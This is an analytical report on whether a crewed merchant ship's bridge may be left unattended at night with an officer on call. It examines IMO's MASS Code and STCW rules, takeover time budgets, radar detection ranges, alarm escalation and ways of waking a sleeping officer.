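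Paragraph 8.7.2 is harder to reconcile with a sleeping officer. IMO reasons that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over", without risk to the outcome of the task. In ordinary English, a sleeping person is neither able nor prepared to take over a ship. An owner could answer that the Code cannot require an instant takeover, because the ample time in 8.7.4 would then be pointless. On this view, "prepared" means that the officer is rested, sober, trained and within reach of an alarm, like an engineer on call.

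That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on the ship staying safe by itself until the officer is ready, because the takeover must not put the task at risk. This condition is hardest to meet in an emergency. Under paragraph 13.4.3, designated operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds. The paragraph does not account for the time they need to reach the controls, and the alarm may be their first warning.

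The watchkeeping provision, 14.3, is the most direct problem. The ship should maintain "an appropriate and effective watch", with duties designed to keep people attentive. Crew on board and remote operators may share the watch if it is clear who is responsible. The provision does not name the autonomous navigation system as a possible watchkeeper. An owner would have to persuade the flag state that a sleeping officer, an alarm and an autonomous system together amount to a watch. The engine-room precedent helps, but STCW spells out that on-call arrangement for engineers, and neither it nor the Code spells one out for navigators.

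So an on-call officer with good equipment could probably satisfy most of these provisions, though paragraphs 8.7.2 and 14.3 would require a lenient flag state. The separate STCW requirement for an officer on the bridge would still apply.

### The remote operations centre and the cabin

The Code is less strict about a watchkeeper ashore. Under paragraph 14.1.3, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a "directly associated location to the navigational bridge". The phrase comes from STCW, where it covers the chartroom. Treating the centre this way allows the STCW watchkeeping provisions to apply to remote operators too.

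IMO's chapter on manning and watchkeeping has no such provision for a cabin. A cabin can't count as a remote operations centre either, because the Code defines that as a place away from the ship. The cabin would not become part of the bridge even if the owner installed screens and controls there and called it a control station, a term that covers any position from which people can control or monitor the ship's functions. The owner could also appeal directly to STCW and compare the cabin with the chartroom. That might work for an officer who was awake and watching the screens, but not for one who was asleep, because a chartroom is a place where the officer on duty works.

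An office ashore can count as part of the bridge, though a cabin on board can't, because the operator ashore is awake and on watch. The arrangement that best fits the Code is therefore for a qualified person ashore to keep the watch while the officers on board sleep, and for the ship to call an officer to the bridge when the situation needs someone there.

This costs more than an alarm in a cabin. The centre needs its own certificate and minimum staffing document for each ship it operates, and enough qualified operators to cover every watch. If the centre takes on a second ship, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. The owner still has to pay someone to stay awake and monitor a system that rarely fails.

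Governments also disagree about the provision. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records that one delegation objected because nobody yet has enough experience with remote operations centres to decide whether they can count as part of the bridge. The delegation wanted to wait for evidence from ships operating under the Code, and insisted that the new text should not change mandatory duties such as bridge watchkeeping. The working group kept the provision anyway. A flag state that uses it is therefore relying on a voluntary code to interpret a binding convention, and another country may not accept that interpretation.

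### How safe is safe enough?

A flag state that approves a ship under the Code should make sure that it offers the levels of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". IMO does not express this standard as an accident rate, so the owner and the flag state agree on criteria for the particular ship, based on the Code's principles and a risk assessment. The assessment has to cover single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

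The word "expected" suggests a comparison with a conventional ship run as the rules intend, with an alert officer, a look-out when needed and a working alarm. This is the better reading, and it sets a stricter standard than a conventional ship like Kairit, whose only watchkeeper was asleep with the watch alarm off. An autonomous ship could easily be safer than Kairit was that night. The stricter comparison is difficult to make because nobody has measured how often alert officers prevent harm. Øie and colleagues did not calculate the risks of their three ships, citing a lack of data and high uncertainty.

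The approval process has five steps, which may overlap. For an unattended bridge, they would look something like this:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The owner describes the ship and its intended use in a document called the concept of operations. It would set out when the bridge may be empty, who is on call, and which tasks belong to people and which to the system.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The flag state examines the design and approves a plan for testing it.
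3. **Testing and simulation.** Engineers test the individual systems and run any simulations before the whole ship goes on trial. The flag state can then issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area.
4. **Final approval.** The ship receives its certificate, with a record that includes the division of tasks and an analysis of the gaps between the ship and existing rules. The four rules above would belong in that analysis.
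5. **Operation.** Surveyors inspect the ship regularly. If the owner changes the equipment or an assumption behind the approval, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be repeated.

During trials, IMO expects extra safeguards, such as operating the ship differently from the final design. The obvious safeguard is to keep an officer on the bridge, but a trial with only that officer can't show how well a sleeping officer takes over. To test that, the owner would need two people, one asleep on call and another who keeps an ordinary watch and steps in only if the first is too slow.

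The fifth step also matters. If the owner gained approval based on a four-minute mustering time, moving the on-call officer to a more distant cabin would change one of the assumptions. A smaller crew might do the same if it left the officer more tired or working deep in the ship more often.

### When the on-call officer is woken

Advocates of the unattended bridge want officers to sleep more, so it matters whether a night on call counts as rest. STCW requires seafarers to have at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. They may split the daily rest into at most two periods, one at least six hours long. If a call-out disturbs the normal rest of a seafarer who is on call, such as when the engine room is unattended, the seafarer must receive adequate compensatory rest under STCW.

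This implies that time on call can count as rest until the alarm sounds. The rule fits an on-call navigator reasonably well, but it does not specify how much compensatory rest is adequate. Suppose the officer goes to bed at 10 p.m., gets up for an alarm at 1 a.m., returns to bed at 3 and rises at 8. The officer has had eight hours in bed, in blocks of three and five, so neither block reaches six hours and the total is two hours short of ten. The officer needs more rest during the day, and while they rest, somebody else has to take the watch or the bridge has to be empty again.

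On a ship with three watchkeeping officers, the other two could probably cover one such night. On a ship with only two navigators, giving one compensatory rest means the other rests less. If crew members are called nearly every night, they could end up no better rested than on an ordinary watch schedule, even if the ship's records show full hours of rest. IMO asks flag states to consider fatigue and sufficient hours of rest when they set the minimum crew, but the Code's manning provisions have no specific rule for a navigator on call. A flag state could require the owner to estimate the number of calls per night and to add an officer if the estimate proves too low.

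### When the rules might change

IMO plans to make the Code mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the following timetable:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Working group resumes, to plan a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code |
| 2028 | Development of the mandatory code, and of a new SOLAS chapter to bring it into force |
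| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | Mandatory code enters into force |

IMO reports that the working group ran out of time in May to discuss how to gather that experience. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory code enter into force in 2036 instead of 2032. The group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, which it may revisit. According to DNV, IMO can adopt the code before it finishes gathering experience. That could help keep the schedule, but IMO might then set the rules before many ships have tested them.

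The December session has no outcome yet because it runs from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The working group's draft instructions are to plan the experience-building phase, design a reporting form, specify a store for the data and decide what to ask of IMO's specialist sub-committees. The reporting form may matter most for the unattended bridge. If it covers how often ships called an officer and how long each takeover took, regulators will have figures for interpreting "ample time".

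A mandatory code will not necessarily permit an empty bridge. IMO plans to develop binding standards for training and watchkeeping separately, after issuing guidance during the experience-building phase. In May the committee also postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal to add provisions on how people and automation interact. Unless governments amend or reinterpret the STCW rule on presence, a ship could comply with a mandatory MASS Code in 2032 and still need an officer on the bridge. The amendment the ALERT partners hope to draft would address this rule directly, so it may matter more to them than the Code does.

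Until then, trials are the most realistic legal route. STCW regulation I/13 lets a flag state authorise trials of automated systems for a limited period, provided they are at least as safe as the ordinary arrangements. The provisional certificate under the MASS Code could accompany such a trial. Some flag states have experience with autonomous ships. IMO mentions a Russian submission on ships under the Russian flag, and Japanese trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Neither example is evidence that a flag state has allowed a crewed ship to leave its bridge empty in ordinary service.

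The flag state's permission may also not be enough near land. During the discussions in May, one government repeated that it has the right to regulate autonomous ships entering its waters. A first trial would be simplest far from land, where the flag state has jurisdiction and ABB's conditions for leaving the bridge are easiest to meet.

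## How early must the ship call for help?

Under the MASS Code, the crew should have "ample time" to take over. No fixed number of minutes would be ample in every case, because a ship overtaking a slow tug has far longer than one meeting a fast container ship. In any encounter, the on-call officer has to take over, and the ship then has to turn or stop, before the collision or grounding happens:

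takeover time + time to manoeuvre < time from the alert to the accident

The time budget ends at the last moment when a person can still prevent harm, so it already leaves time for the manoeuvre. The takeover time therefore only has to be shorter than the time budget.

Two ships that meet head-on, each making 18 knots, close at 36 knots, or 0.6 nautical miles a minute. This example assumes they have to start turning by the time they are 3 miles apart, five minutes before they would meet, though a small, maneuverable ship could turn later. If the officer needs 3 minutes to take over, the ships come 1.8 miles closer in that time, so the system has to call at 4.8 miles. With a 10-minute takeover it has to call at 9 miles, and with a 20-minute takeover at 15.

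Officers of the watch already make calls like this when they summon the master. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 captains to recall such calls. The captains put the time budget at 10.3 minutes on average in their most recent emergency and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one, and said they had taken over in about three minutes. They most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful reason for a call, although they had probably dealt with such situations many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called them too late. These are averages from memory, but they suggest that a ship with an unattended bridge would have to call earlier than officers do now. Eight minutes would be too short for a sleeping crew member who needs ten to take over, and no officer would be handling the ship in the meantime.

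### Constrained autonomy

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF have turned this condition into a rule they call constrained autonomy. Under this rule, the automation may control the ship alone only while it can guarantee the crew a set minimum time to respond. Rødseth's *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (2018) presents the idea as a way to improve the interface between people and automation and make autonomous functions easier to test.

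The rule compares two times, which Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define for a given operational scenario:

- **T_MR**, the maximum response time, is the longest an operator could take to get to the controls, acquire situational awareness and "be ready to perform actions to maintain safety".
- **T_DL**, the response deadline, is "the minimum time that the automation can maintain safe operation" of the process or equipment in question.

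The criterion for safe operation is

T_DL > T_MR

T_MR is the longest takeover time to expect, and T_DL is the shortest time budget. If an officer usually takes over in 4 minutes but occasionally needs 12, the ship has to allow 12.

The definition of T_DL has changed between papers. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) defines it as the shortest possible time from when the automation detects a potential problem until it has to start a fallback procedure. In 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg defined it as the minimum time the automation can "look ahead" and reliably predict that it will not need the operator. For example, a ship with a dead engine, drifting 200 miles from land in calm weather, may be safe for hours, so its T_DL is long under the 2020 definition. Under the 2023 definition it is zero, because the ship already needs an operator.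 The 2023 definition is a better test of whether an officer can go to bed, while the 2020 definition is more useful for timing the alarm.

Rødseth and Wennersberg also describe an intermediate mode, "operator assisted", in which the automation can control the ship but can't predict for how long. The bridge can't be left empty, even though the ship might sail all night without trouble, because nobody knows when the automation will need help.

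The rule also affects where designers set the limit that triggers a call. Each automatic system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. A system that called only on leaving this domain would need an officer at once, so it has to stay within a smaller set of conditions, from which the officer still has time to arrive before the system reaches the limit of its design domain. Under the MASS Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its domain, and the alerts to consider include one for when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" that domain. IMO gives no lead time for this alert, but a sleeping officer needs it before the system reaches the limit, with a lead time set by T_MR.

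Rødseth and colleagues take the ship's deadline to be the shortest deadline among all its functions, not only navigation. If the navigation system can operate without help for 40 minutes and the power supply for three hours, but a failing pump will cause the engine to overheat in 8 minutes, the ship's deadline is 8 minutes.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth allowed less than 10 minutes for a sleeping crew in 2020, but the figure in the later papers is about 20. In the head-on example, the longer time moves the call from 9 miles to 15. All these values are indicative, and the researchers expected further work to change them.

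### Predicting the end of safe conditions

Some calls are easy to time because the officer knows about them before the voyage. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* (2021), distinguish expected from unexpected exits from the design domain. A ship that can navigate itself only in deep water will need an officer when it reaches the shallows, and the voyage plan shows when that will be, so the officer can set an alarm clock. The paper comes from Germany's B ZERO project, which aims to leave the bridge empty for up to eight hours. In the project's process for a planned handover, the officer first checks whether the ship is in the middle of a manoeuvre and, if so, waits until it is over. A planned call should therefore come early enough to allow for that wait.

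*Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021), written for the same project, describes how planners label each phase of the voyage as suitable or unsuitable for autonomous operation. Unsuitable phases include shallow water, dangerous areas, areas where traffic controllers ashore monitor shipping, and places where bad weather is forecast. The system must hand over at least 12 minutes before the ship enters an unsuitable phase.

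Other conditions change gradually enough for the system to extrapolate. Wind rises and visibility falls over minutes or hours, and a forecast gives further warning. For traffic, the computer estimates another vessel's course and speed from successive radar positions, then extends both ships' tracks in straight lines to calculate how near they will pass (the closest point of approach, or CPA) and the time until then (TCPA). The prediction fails if either ship turns. Rødseth and colleagues note that weather and obstacles can be modelled, but it is generally impossible to know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation.

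Fjørtoft and Rødseth explain how to calculate a deadline from such predictions. They divide the ship's situation into states, defined by visibility, CPA and TCPA. A ship following its track in clear water is in the first state. It moves to the second when another vessel will pass within a mile, to a third if the conflict gets worse, and finally to a fallback state, in their example a full stop. For each path from the present state to the fallback state, the designer adds up the shortest times the steps could take. The deadline is the total for the quickest path:

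T_DL = the minimum, over all paths to the fallback state, of the sum of the times along the path

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three states last at least 12, 6 and 4 minutes. The deadline from the first state is then 22 minutes, enough for an officer who needs 20. If a fog bank could take the ship from the first state straight to the third in 5 minutes, the deadline would be only 9 minutes (5 plus 4), and the officer couldn't go to bed. An analysis that overlooked this one path would wrongly give 22 minutes.

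The method also needs a definite time for every state, which software doesn't always provide. In some situations, nobody can tell beforehand whether the automation will find a safe way through. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest either setting a time limit after which the system must call or leaving such situations to a person from the start. Both options make the deadline calculable, but they lead to more calls or more hours with somebody on the bridge.

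### Events that come without warning

An engine can stop or a radar can fail without measurable warning. In the calculation above, such a failure is a path that takes almost no time. If it led straight to danger, T_DL would always be close to zero and the bridge could never be empty. The designers therefore have to show that the ship would stay safe for at least T_MR after any failure they consider credible, either because other equipment takes over or because there is nothing nearby to hit.

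A ship whose engine fails in mid-ocean has a good deal of time before it could run aground. If it drifts at 2 knots and the nearest shoal is 50 miles away, it has about a day. If it is a mile upwind of a reef, it has half an hour.

Losing the radar is a harder case because the ship can no longer confirm that the water is empty. If the last radar picture showed no ship within 12 miles, one just beyond that range could still be approaching head-on. With both ships making 18 knots, it would come within 3 miles in 15 minutes. That leaves a 5-minute margin for a 10-minute takeover, but a 20-minute takeover would be too slow. A boat too small to appear on the last picture could be much closer.

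A second radar helps only if it is ready to take over. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers radars installed since July 2008, allows a set 4 minutes to start from cold but only 5 seconds from standby. Two ships approaching head-on at 18 knots each close 2.4 miles in 4 minutes, so the spare should stay on standby all night. The MASS Code also lists a loss of redundancy among the events that should raise an alert. The system can then call the crew member when the first radar fails and the second still works, which gives some notice before a total loss of radar.

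In the B ZERO project, an officer must take over if any of 12 systems fails, including radar, satellite positioning, steering gear and propulsion. According to Ugé and Hochgeschurz, the alarm system is also on the list, so the ship needs another way to report that the alarm has failed. These conditions don't specify how the system should manage until the officer arrives. For that interval, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes software that suggests a single cautious manoeuvre, or none, and lets a person override it immediately.

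### How far the ship can see

A small boat may also appear with very little warning, even when every sensor works. Suppose the ship is making 18 knots and a fishing boat comes towards it at 8 knots, so they close at 26 knots. If the radar first detects the boat at 3 miles, they will meet in 6.9 minutes, which includes any time needed to manoeuvre. If the ship had to turn by 3 miles, as in the head-on example, the time budget would already be zero. Even if it could safely wait until 1 mile, the officer would have only 4.6 minutes.

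The table gives the distance at which the system has to call in each encounter. The one-minute row roughly represents an operator ashore.

| Takeover time | Two ships at 18 knots each, turning by 3 miles | 18-knot ship and 8-knot boat, turning by 1 mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 miles | 1.4 miles |
| 3 minutes | 4.8 miles | 2.3 miles |
| 10 minutes | 9 miles | 5.3 miles |
| 20 minutes | 15 miles | 9.7 miles |
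| 60 minutes | 39 miles | 27 miles |

Radar is the main sensor at these distances. IMO's *Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (1981) required a radar with its antenna 15 metres above the sea to show a 5,000-ton ship at 7 miles, a 10-metre boat at 3 miles and a navigational buoy at 2 miles. These were minimum ranges in good conditions, and many radars do better. If the radar detects the oncoming ship only at 7 miles, the officer has 6.7 minutes, enough for the 3-minute takeover but not for the 10-minute one. At 20 miles, near the limit set by the curve of the earth, the officer has 28 minutes. This supports Rødseth and Wennersberg, who think a 20-minute response may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. The full hour that Lehtovaara and Tervo allow would require detection at 39 miles, far beyond the horizon.

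The same radar won't detect targets as far away in bad weather. The newer standard measures detection without rain or waves, and counts a target as detected if it appears in at least 8 of 10 scans. IMO warns that real ranges may be longer or shorter, depending on factors such as the target's material and atmospheric conditions. Manufacturers must state in the manual how much performance they expect the radar to lose in light and heavy rain and in two sea states. Designers of an unattended bridge should use those reduced figures. Even in clear conditions, an X-band radar only has to detect a one-metre-high channel marker at 2 miles, and an S-band radar at 1 mile. S-band is meant to maintain detection in rain, fog and rough seas, so the radar best suited to bad weather may detect the smallest objects later.

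The computer also needs more than one echo to work out where a vessel is going. If that takes a minute, the fishing boat is already at 2.6 miles when the system can first assess the danger.

The automatic identification system (AIS) is quicker to interpret, because each vessel broadcasts its own position, course and speed by VHF radio. The signal carries roughly as far as the line of sight between the two antennas, so large ships usually receive each other's signals while still well over 9 miles apart. But many small boats carry no AIS, and a crew can switch it off. AIS therefore helps most with ships that the radar would probably have detected in time anyway.

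Cameras can recognise things that radar shows only as a dot, but they rarely detect them from farther away. In haze with a visibility of 3 miles, a camera can't confirm an oncoming ship until its own ship has to turn. At night it depends largely on the other vessel's lights. Under the collision regulations, the masthead light of a ship 50 metres or longer must be visible at 6 miles, but that of a boat under 12 metres only at 2, and its coloured sidelights at 1. A sensitive camera may do better, but designers can't count on it to detect a dim light beyond the required range. At 2 miles, the fishing boat is 4.6 minutes away.

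Good sensors can give a sleeping officer enough notice of a large ship on the open sea. They usually can't for a small boat, so the autonomous navigation system has to avoid it without help. Unless designers can show that the system does this reliably, the bridge shouldn't be empty wherever small boats are likely. A watchkeeper ashore could respond in time if the connection worked and the boat was visible on the cameras and radar.

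### When the bridge may be empty

The most detailed published attempt to turn this reasoning into limits comes from B ZERO. Ugé and Hochgeschurz started from the literature, sent a questionnaire to six project partners, four of them with nautical experience, and settled a first version in two workshops. In some cases the officer who comes to the bridge only evaluates the situation and may leave the system in control, and in others the officer must take over. These are some of the limits:

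| Condition | The system calls when | The officer must |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship has to give way | CPA is 1.5 miles or less and TCPA 12 minutes or less | evaluate |
| Other ship has to give way | CPA is 1.5 miles or less and TCPA 15 minutes or less | evaluate |
| Lost radar contact | it happens within 12 miles and there is no AIS data | evaluate |
| Visibility | it is 3 miles or less | evaluate |
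| Roll | it reaches 10 degrees | evaluate |
| Wind | it reaches force 8 | take over |
| Water under the keel | it is 50 metres or less | take over |
| Traffic | it is heavy (not yet defined) | take over |

The traffic limits give the officer less time than they seem to, because TCPA measures the time until the ships are closest, not the time until one has to turn. In the head-on encounter both ships have to give way, so the system calls 12 minutes ahead, at 7.2 miles. The manoeuvre takes 5 of those minutes, which leaves the officer 7. When the other ship has to give way, the limit is 15 minutes, which leaves 10. An officer who was awake and nearby might manage that, but not one who needs the 20 minutes that Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest. The call is only a second line of protection, because the system is meant to prevent such close encounters by itself. But the call would then come after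 the system's own attempt had failed, when the officer most needs time.

The limits for wind and visibility have a different weakness because they describe present conditions and allow no lead time. If the system can safely handle wind only up to force 8, a ship that calls at force 8 calls too late by the full time the crew member needs to take over. Designers could have the ship call when force 8 is forecast, or set the limit well below force 8. Ugé and Hochgeschurz let the master adjust such limits to suit the ship and crew, which is sensible, though a master who wants an undisturbed night could also loosen them. The two authors call their list preliminary and expect to refine it.

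The project's roll limit of 10 degrees matches the newer radar standard, under which rolling or pitching up to 10 degrees should not substantially impair detection. But its pitch limit of 25 degrees is well beyond the range the standard covers.

Requiring more than 50 metres of water under the keel keeps the ship out of much of the coastal sea, including most of the southern North Sea. Land is easier to allow for than traffic because it doesn't move and is on the chart. At 18 knots, a ship gets 6 miles closer to land during a 20-minute takeover, while two such ships meeting head-on get 12 miles closer to each other. But small boats gather near the coast, and a ship has less room there to drift after a breakdown or to turn away from one vessel without approaching another. Staying well offshore addresses all of these problems, although yachts and fishing boats do cross oceans.

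Slowing down also gives the crew member more time to take over. If the ship slowed from 18 knots to 10, the fishing boat detected at 3 miles would be 10 minutes away instead of 7. An owner could therefore have the ship sail more slowly at night, but here that would gain only three minutes and make the passage longer.

### The cost of calling too early

Most distant ships never become a danger, but when the system first detects a ship, it can't yet determine whether that ship will. Calling a crew member at the first sign of anything would therefore avoid dangerously late calls, but many of the calls would be unnecessary.

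Predictions get less accurate with distance. Suppose the system misjudges another ship's direction of approach by 5 degrees. This shifts the predicted closest approach by 0.4 miles when the ship is 4.8 miles away, but by 1.3 miles when it is 15 miles away. At the longer distance, a ship that would pass 2.5 miles away could appear to pass at 1.2 miles, inside B ZERO's limit of 1.5, and the system would call the officer unnecessarily. The error can also make a ship on a dangerous course look harmless until it is closer.

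The number of calls depends heavily on the rule for when to call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one ship for every 1,000 square miles of sea and that ships approach one another at 20 knots on average, from random directions. The number that come within a given distance each hour is the density times the speed times twice the distance. If the system calls whenever a ship comes within 4.8 miles, it will call about 1.5 times in an eight-hour night. At 9 miles it will call about 3 times, and at 15 miles nearly 5. If it calls only about ships that will pass within 1.5 miles, with perfect predictions, it will call about once every two nights, however early it calls. Prediction errors of up to 1.3 miles could raise this to nearly one call a night. Predicting the closest approach therefore leads to far fewer calls than reacting to any ship in range, and more accurate predictions would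 let the crew member sleep more.

Real traffic is concentrated along routes, so one night may bring no calls and the next a dozen. Many predicted conflicts also disappear once one ship turns. A system that waits to see whether its own manoeuvre works will wake the officer less often, but each delay leaves the officer less time to take over.

Under the MASS Code, the crew should have ample time, but alert management should be able to minimise alerts, especially urgent ones, with no more than one per situation if practicable. IMO has not set an acceptable number of calls per night, and nobody has yet measured how often these ships would wake their officers.

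Broken sleep could also cancel part of the benefit of calling early. An officer who has been woken twice since midnight may take longer to respond to the third alarm, which raises T_MR and forces the system to call even earlier. Officers who find most calls pointless may also stop hurrying or silence the alarm, as some masters already do with the watch alarm. Before leaving the bridge empty, the crew should therefore estimate how many calls the route and traffic are likely to produce. If they expect several, it may be safer to have an officer stay on watch and hand over to a rested colleague in the morning.

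## How does the alarm reach someone asleep or far from the bridge?

To get an alert from the ship's sensors to the on-call officer, the system must recognise the event, choose its priority, select whom to call, sound the alarm, wait for an acknowledgement and, if none comes, call somebody else. The obvious model is the unattended engine room, which already calls engineers this way every night. Its alarms wake engineers more often than they should, and it depends on an officer who is awake on the bridge.

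### The engineer on call

Chapter II-1 of SOLAS, which sets the conditions for leaving an engine room unattended, requires the alarm to be connected to the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, to at least one of their cabins. If the engine's cooling water overheats at 2 a.m., an alarm sounds in the unattended engine control room and in the duty engineer's cabin. The engineer gets up, goes down to the control room and deals with it there.

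If nobody attends to the alarm "locally" within "a limited time", the system has to set off a second alarm that all the engineers can hear in their accommodation. SOLAS doesn't specify the limit in minutes, but designers usually allow a few. Because the engineer has to attend to the alarm locally, silencing the buzzer from bed isn't enough.

The system must also alert the bridge to anything that needs the attention of the officer of the watch. That officer is awake and, even if the automatic escalation fails, can telephone the duty engineer, wake the chief engineer, slow the ship down or send the look-out to knock on a cabin door. When the bridge is also unattended, an unanswered engine alarm can only go to other people who are asleep.

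Fire rules require ships carrying more than 36 passengers to send their fire alarms to a control station that always has somebody in it. Øie and colleagues take an unattended engine room to need such a station too. The bridge can serve as one only while somebody is there, so they conclude that an empty bridge conflicts directly with this rule, but they leave the conflict off their list of four obstacles. The rule they quote doesn't cover cargo ships, though a cargo ship has the same practical difficulty, because if its owner wants to leave the bridge empty, the engine room also needs a new backup.

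### Three ships and a two-day workshop

Øie and colleagues also studied how a call to the bridge can fail. They first described their three A3-B1 ships in detail, then held a workshop near Oslo on 11 and 12 September 2019. Six of the eleven participants came from DNV GL, and the others came from the European Maritime Safety Agency, the Norwegian and Finnish maritime authorities, a ship management company and the Norwegian shipowners' association.

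The group worked through the ships' functions, using nine scenarios as prompts. For each function they asked where the system's limits lay, what the person on board had to do when the ship exceeded a limit, and how that could go wrong. DNV GL's staff had filled in part of the log beforehand, which saved time but may have steered the discussion. The finished log had 57 entries, and the group used 38 of them in two fault trees, one for a collision and one for a capsize.

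A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must all happen together. In the collision tree, the officer may fail to reach the bridge because they chose not to go or were unable to. They are unable to go if they never learned of the event, or if they learned of it but couldn't get there.

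This failure appears twice in the tree, so one flat battery could remove two safeguards. An officer who doesn't arrive can't radio the other ship early on to agree which ship will turn, and can't take over later if the system fails to avoid the collision.

The trees have no probabilities, so the study lists ways the call can fail but can't show which matter most. The cargo ships' crews work 12-hour shifts, so the person called first is normally awake and working, and the sleeping crew member is the backup. But ABB's on-call officer is asleep when the first call comes.

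### How the call can fail

Some failures happen before any alarm sounds, because designers set a limit wrongly or left one out. In one of the workshop's scenarios, the system can't tell kayaks from floating timber. In another, the ship meets a sailing boat in distress in mid-ocean. If the boat's radio is dead and its crew can only wave, an officer looking out of the window might realize they need help, but the system may detect only a small boat that is not in the way.

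On all three ships, the person on duty carries a portable device that sounds the alarm and gives basic information, but the details are available only on the bridge. They may miss the alarm if the device breaks or runs out of battery, if they leave it in another room, or if they can't hear it over the machinery.

A person who hears the alarm may still arrive late. Øie and colleagues give the example of someone working inside a tank, who needs time to climb out. Others may decide not to go. An officer who has hurried to the bridge twenty times, only to find each time that the system had already solved the problem, will expect the same next time. Officers are more tempted to stay where they are when they are busy or the alarm doesn't make clear how serious the event is.

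The backup may also fail to respond, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. Suppose, for illustration, that the on-duty officer misses 1 call in 50 and the backup misses 1 in 10. If these failures are independent, both will miss the same call 1 time in 500. With a call every second night, that would happen about once every three years.

If the radio network linking both devices is down for 1 call in 200, about 1 call in 140 reaches neither officer, or more than one a year. The shared network causes most of these missed calls, although it is much more reliable than either officer. A second portable device would help little, but a wired alarm in the cabin would avoid the network.

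### Calling earlier when the officer is farther away

Øie and colleagues propose several remedies, many of them simple. The crew should have a routine for carrying the alarm device and a way to fasten it to their overalls. The device should be robust, with a good signal and a noticeable light and sound everywhere they work. If the on-duty officer doesn't acknowledge an alarm, the system should notify the off-duty officer. They also recommend a plan for when one of the ship's two navigators is ill or injured, and cross-training so that everyone on board has the minimum skills to keep the ship safe.

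They would also require the officer to be on or near the bridge in conditions such as dense traffic, poor visibility or a narrow passage. This is the most dependable remedy because the officer doesn't have to be called, but it reduces the hours when the bridge can be empty.

The most interesting proposal is to sound the alarm earlier when the officer is farther from the bridge. Suppose the officer needs 3 minutes to get there from the mess room and 12 from the bottom of a cargo hold. If two ships are closing head-on at 36 knots, the system has to call an officer in the hold 9 minutes earlier than one in the mess room, when the other ship is 5.4 nautical miles farther away.

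This works only if the ship can detect the danger that early. In the same encounter, a radar that picks up the other ship at 20 miles gives the officer 28 minutes. If the officer needs 30 minutes to stop work in a tank, climb out and reach the bridge, they will arrive too late however the alarm is adjusted, so the on-call officer shouldn't enter tanks. The system also needs the officer's location. If it tracks the portable device, the location will be wrong whenever the officer leaves the device behind. It would be safer to assume that the officer is always in the farthest place they are allowed to go, and asleep at night.

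Some of the proposals are in tension. To make radio contact with other ships more reliable, Øie and colleagues want the system to notify the officer whenever it starts a radio exchange with another vessel. They also want to limit the number of notifications so that officers don't tire of them. Both may be possible during the day. At night, an officer notified of every routine exchange would get little sleep, so these messages should appear on a screen without sound unless the exchange fails.

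### What wakes a sleeper

Øie and colleagues ask for "sufficient" sound and light but give no levels, and neither does the alerts chapter of IMO's MASS Code. IMO's rules for life-saving equipment, however, require the general emergency alarm to reach at least 75 decibels at the sleeping position in a cabin and to be at least 10 decibels louder than the normal background noise. An alarm for the on-call officer should meet at least the same standard.

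A loud alarm may not wake a tired person. Kairit's chief officer slept through the telephone and radio alarms on his own bridge. People are generally hardest to wake from deep sleep, which comes mostly in the first few hours of the night. A lack of sleep makes it deeper, so the officers who most need an unattended bridge may be the hardest to wake.

Research on smoke alarms has found that a low tone of about 520 hertz, with many overtones, wakes people more reliably than the thin beep of around 3,000 hertz that many household alarms produce. Older people and others with hearing loss often miss high tones, and years of work near ships' engines can damage hearing. A vibrating pad under the pillow or mattress also wakes many sleepers. Flashing lights alone are much less reliable, though they help an officer who is awake in a noisy place.

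This research took place on land, mostly in bedrooms and laboratories. A ship's vibration might make the vibrating pad harder to notice, and some seafarers sleep with earplugs. The cabin alarm should therefore combine a loud, low-pitched sound with vibration, and the crew should test it at sea with the engine running. An unannounced drill at 3 a.m. would be a better test than asking an officer who is awake whether the alarm is audible.

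### Too many alarms

Even an alarm that wakes everybody becomes less useful if it rings too often. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, studied the alarms on 15 ships for the classification society Lloyd's Register and collected the opinions of 65 watchkeepers. Smith, in *Lloyd's Register report suggests alarms could be contributing to serious incidents at sea*, reports that the number of bridge alarms per hour had risen over two decades by 197% on the open sea, 70% in coastal waters and 6% in confined waters.

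The increase was therefore greatest on the open sea, where an owner would most want to leave the bridge empty. The bridge figures may not be typical, because Schliemann-Haug observed bridge alarms on only two ships, both technical sisters. But both were modern and complied with IMO's standard for managing bridge alerts, so compliance alone doesn't keep the number of alarms down.

Marine Link reports that bridge alarms peaked at 74 an hour. Some types of ship averaged 2,500 engine-room alarms a day, with a peak of 22,500. Most of these alarms don't require waking anyone, but on an unattended bridge the system has to select the ones that do. If it wrongly holds one back, the officer won't know to respond.

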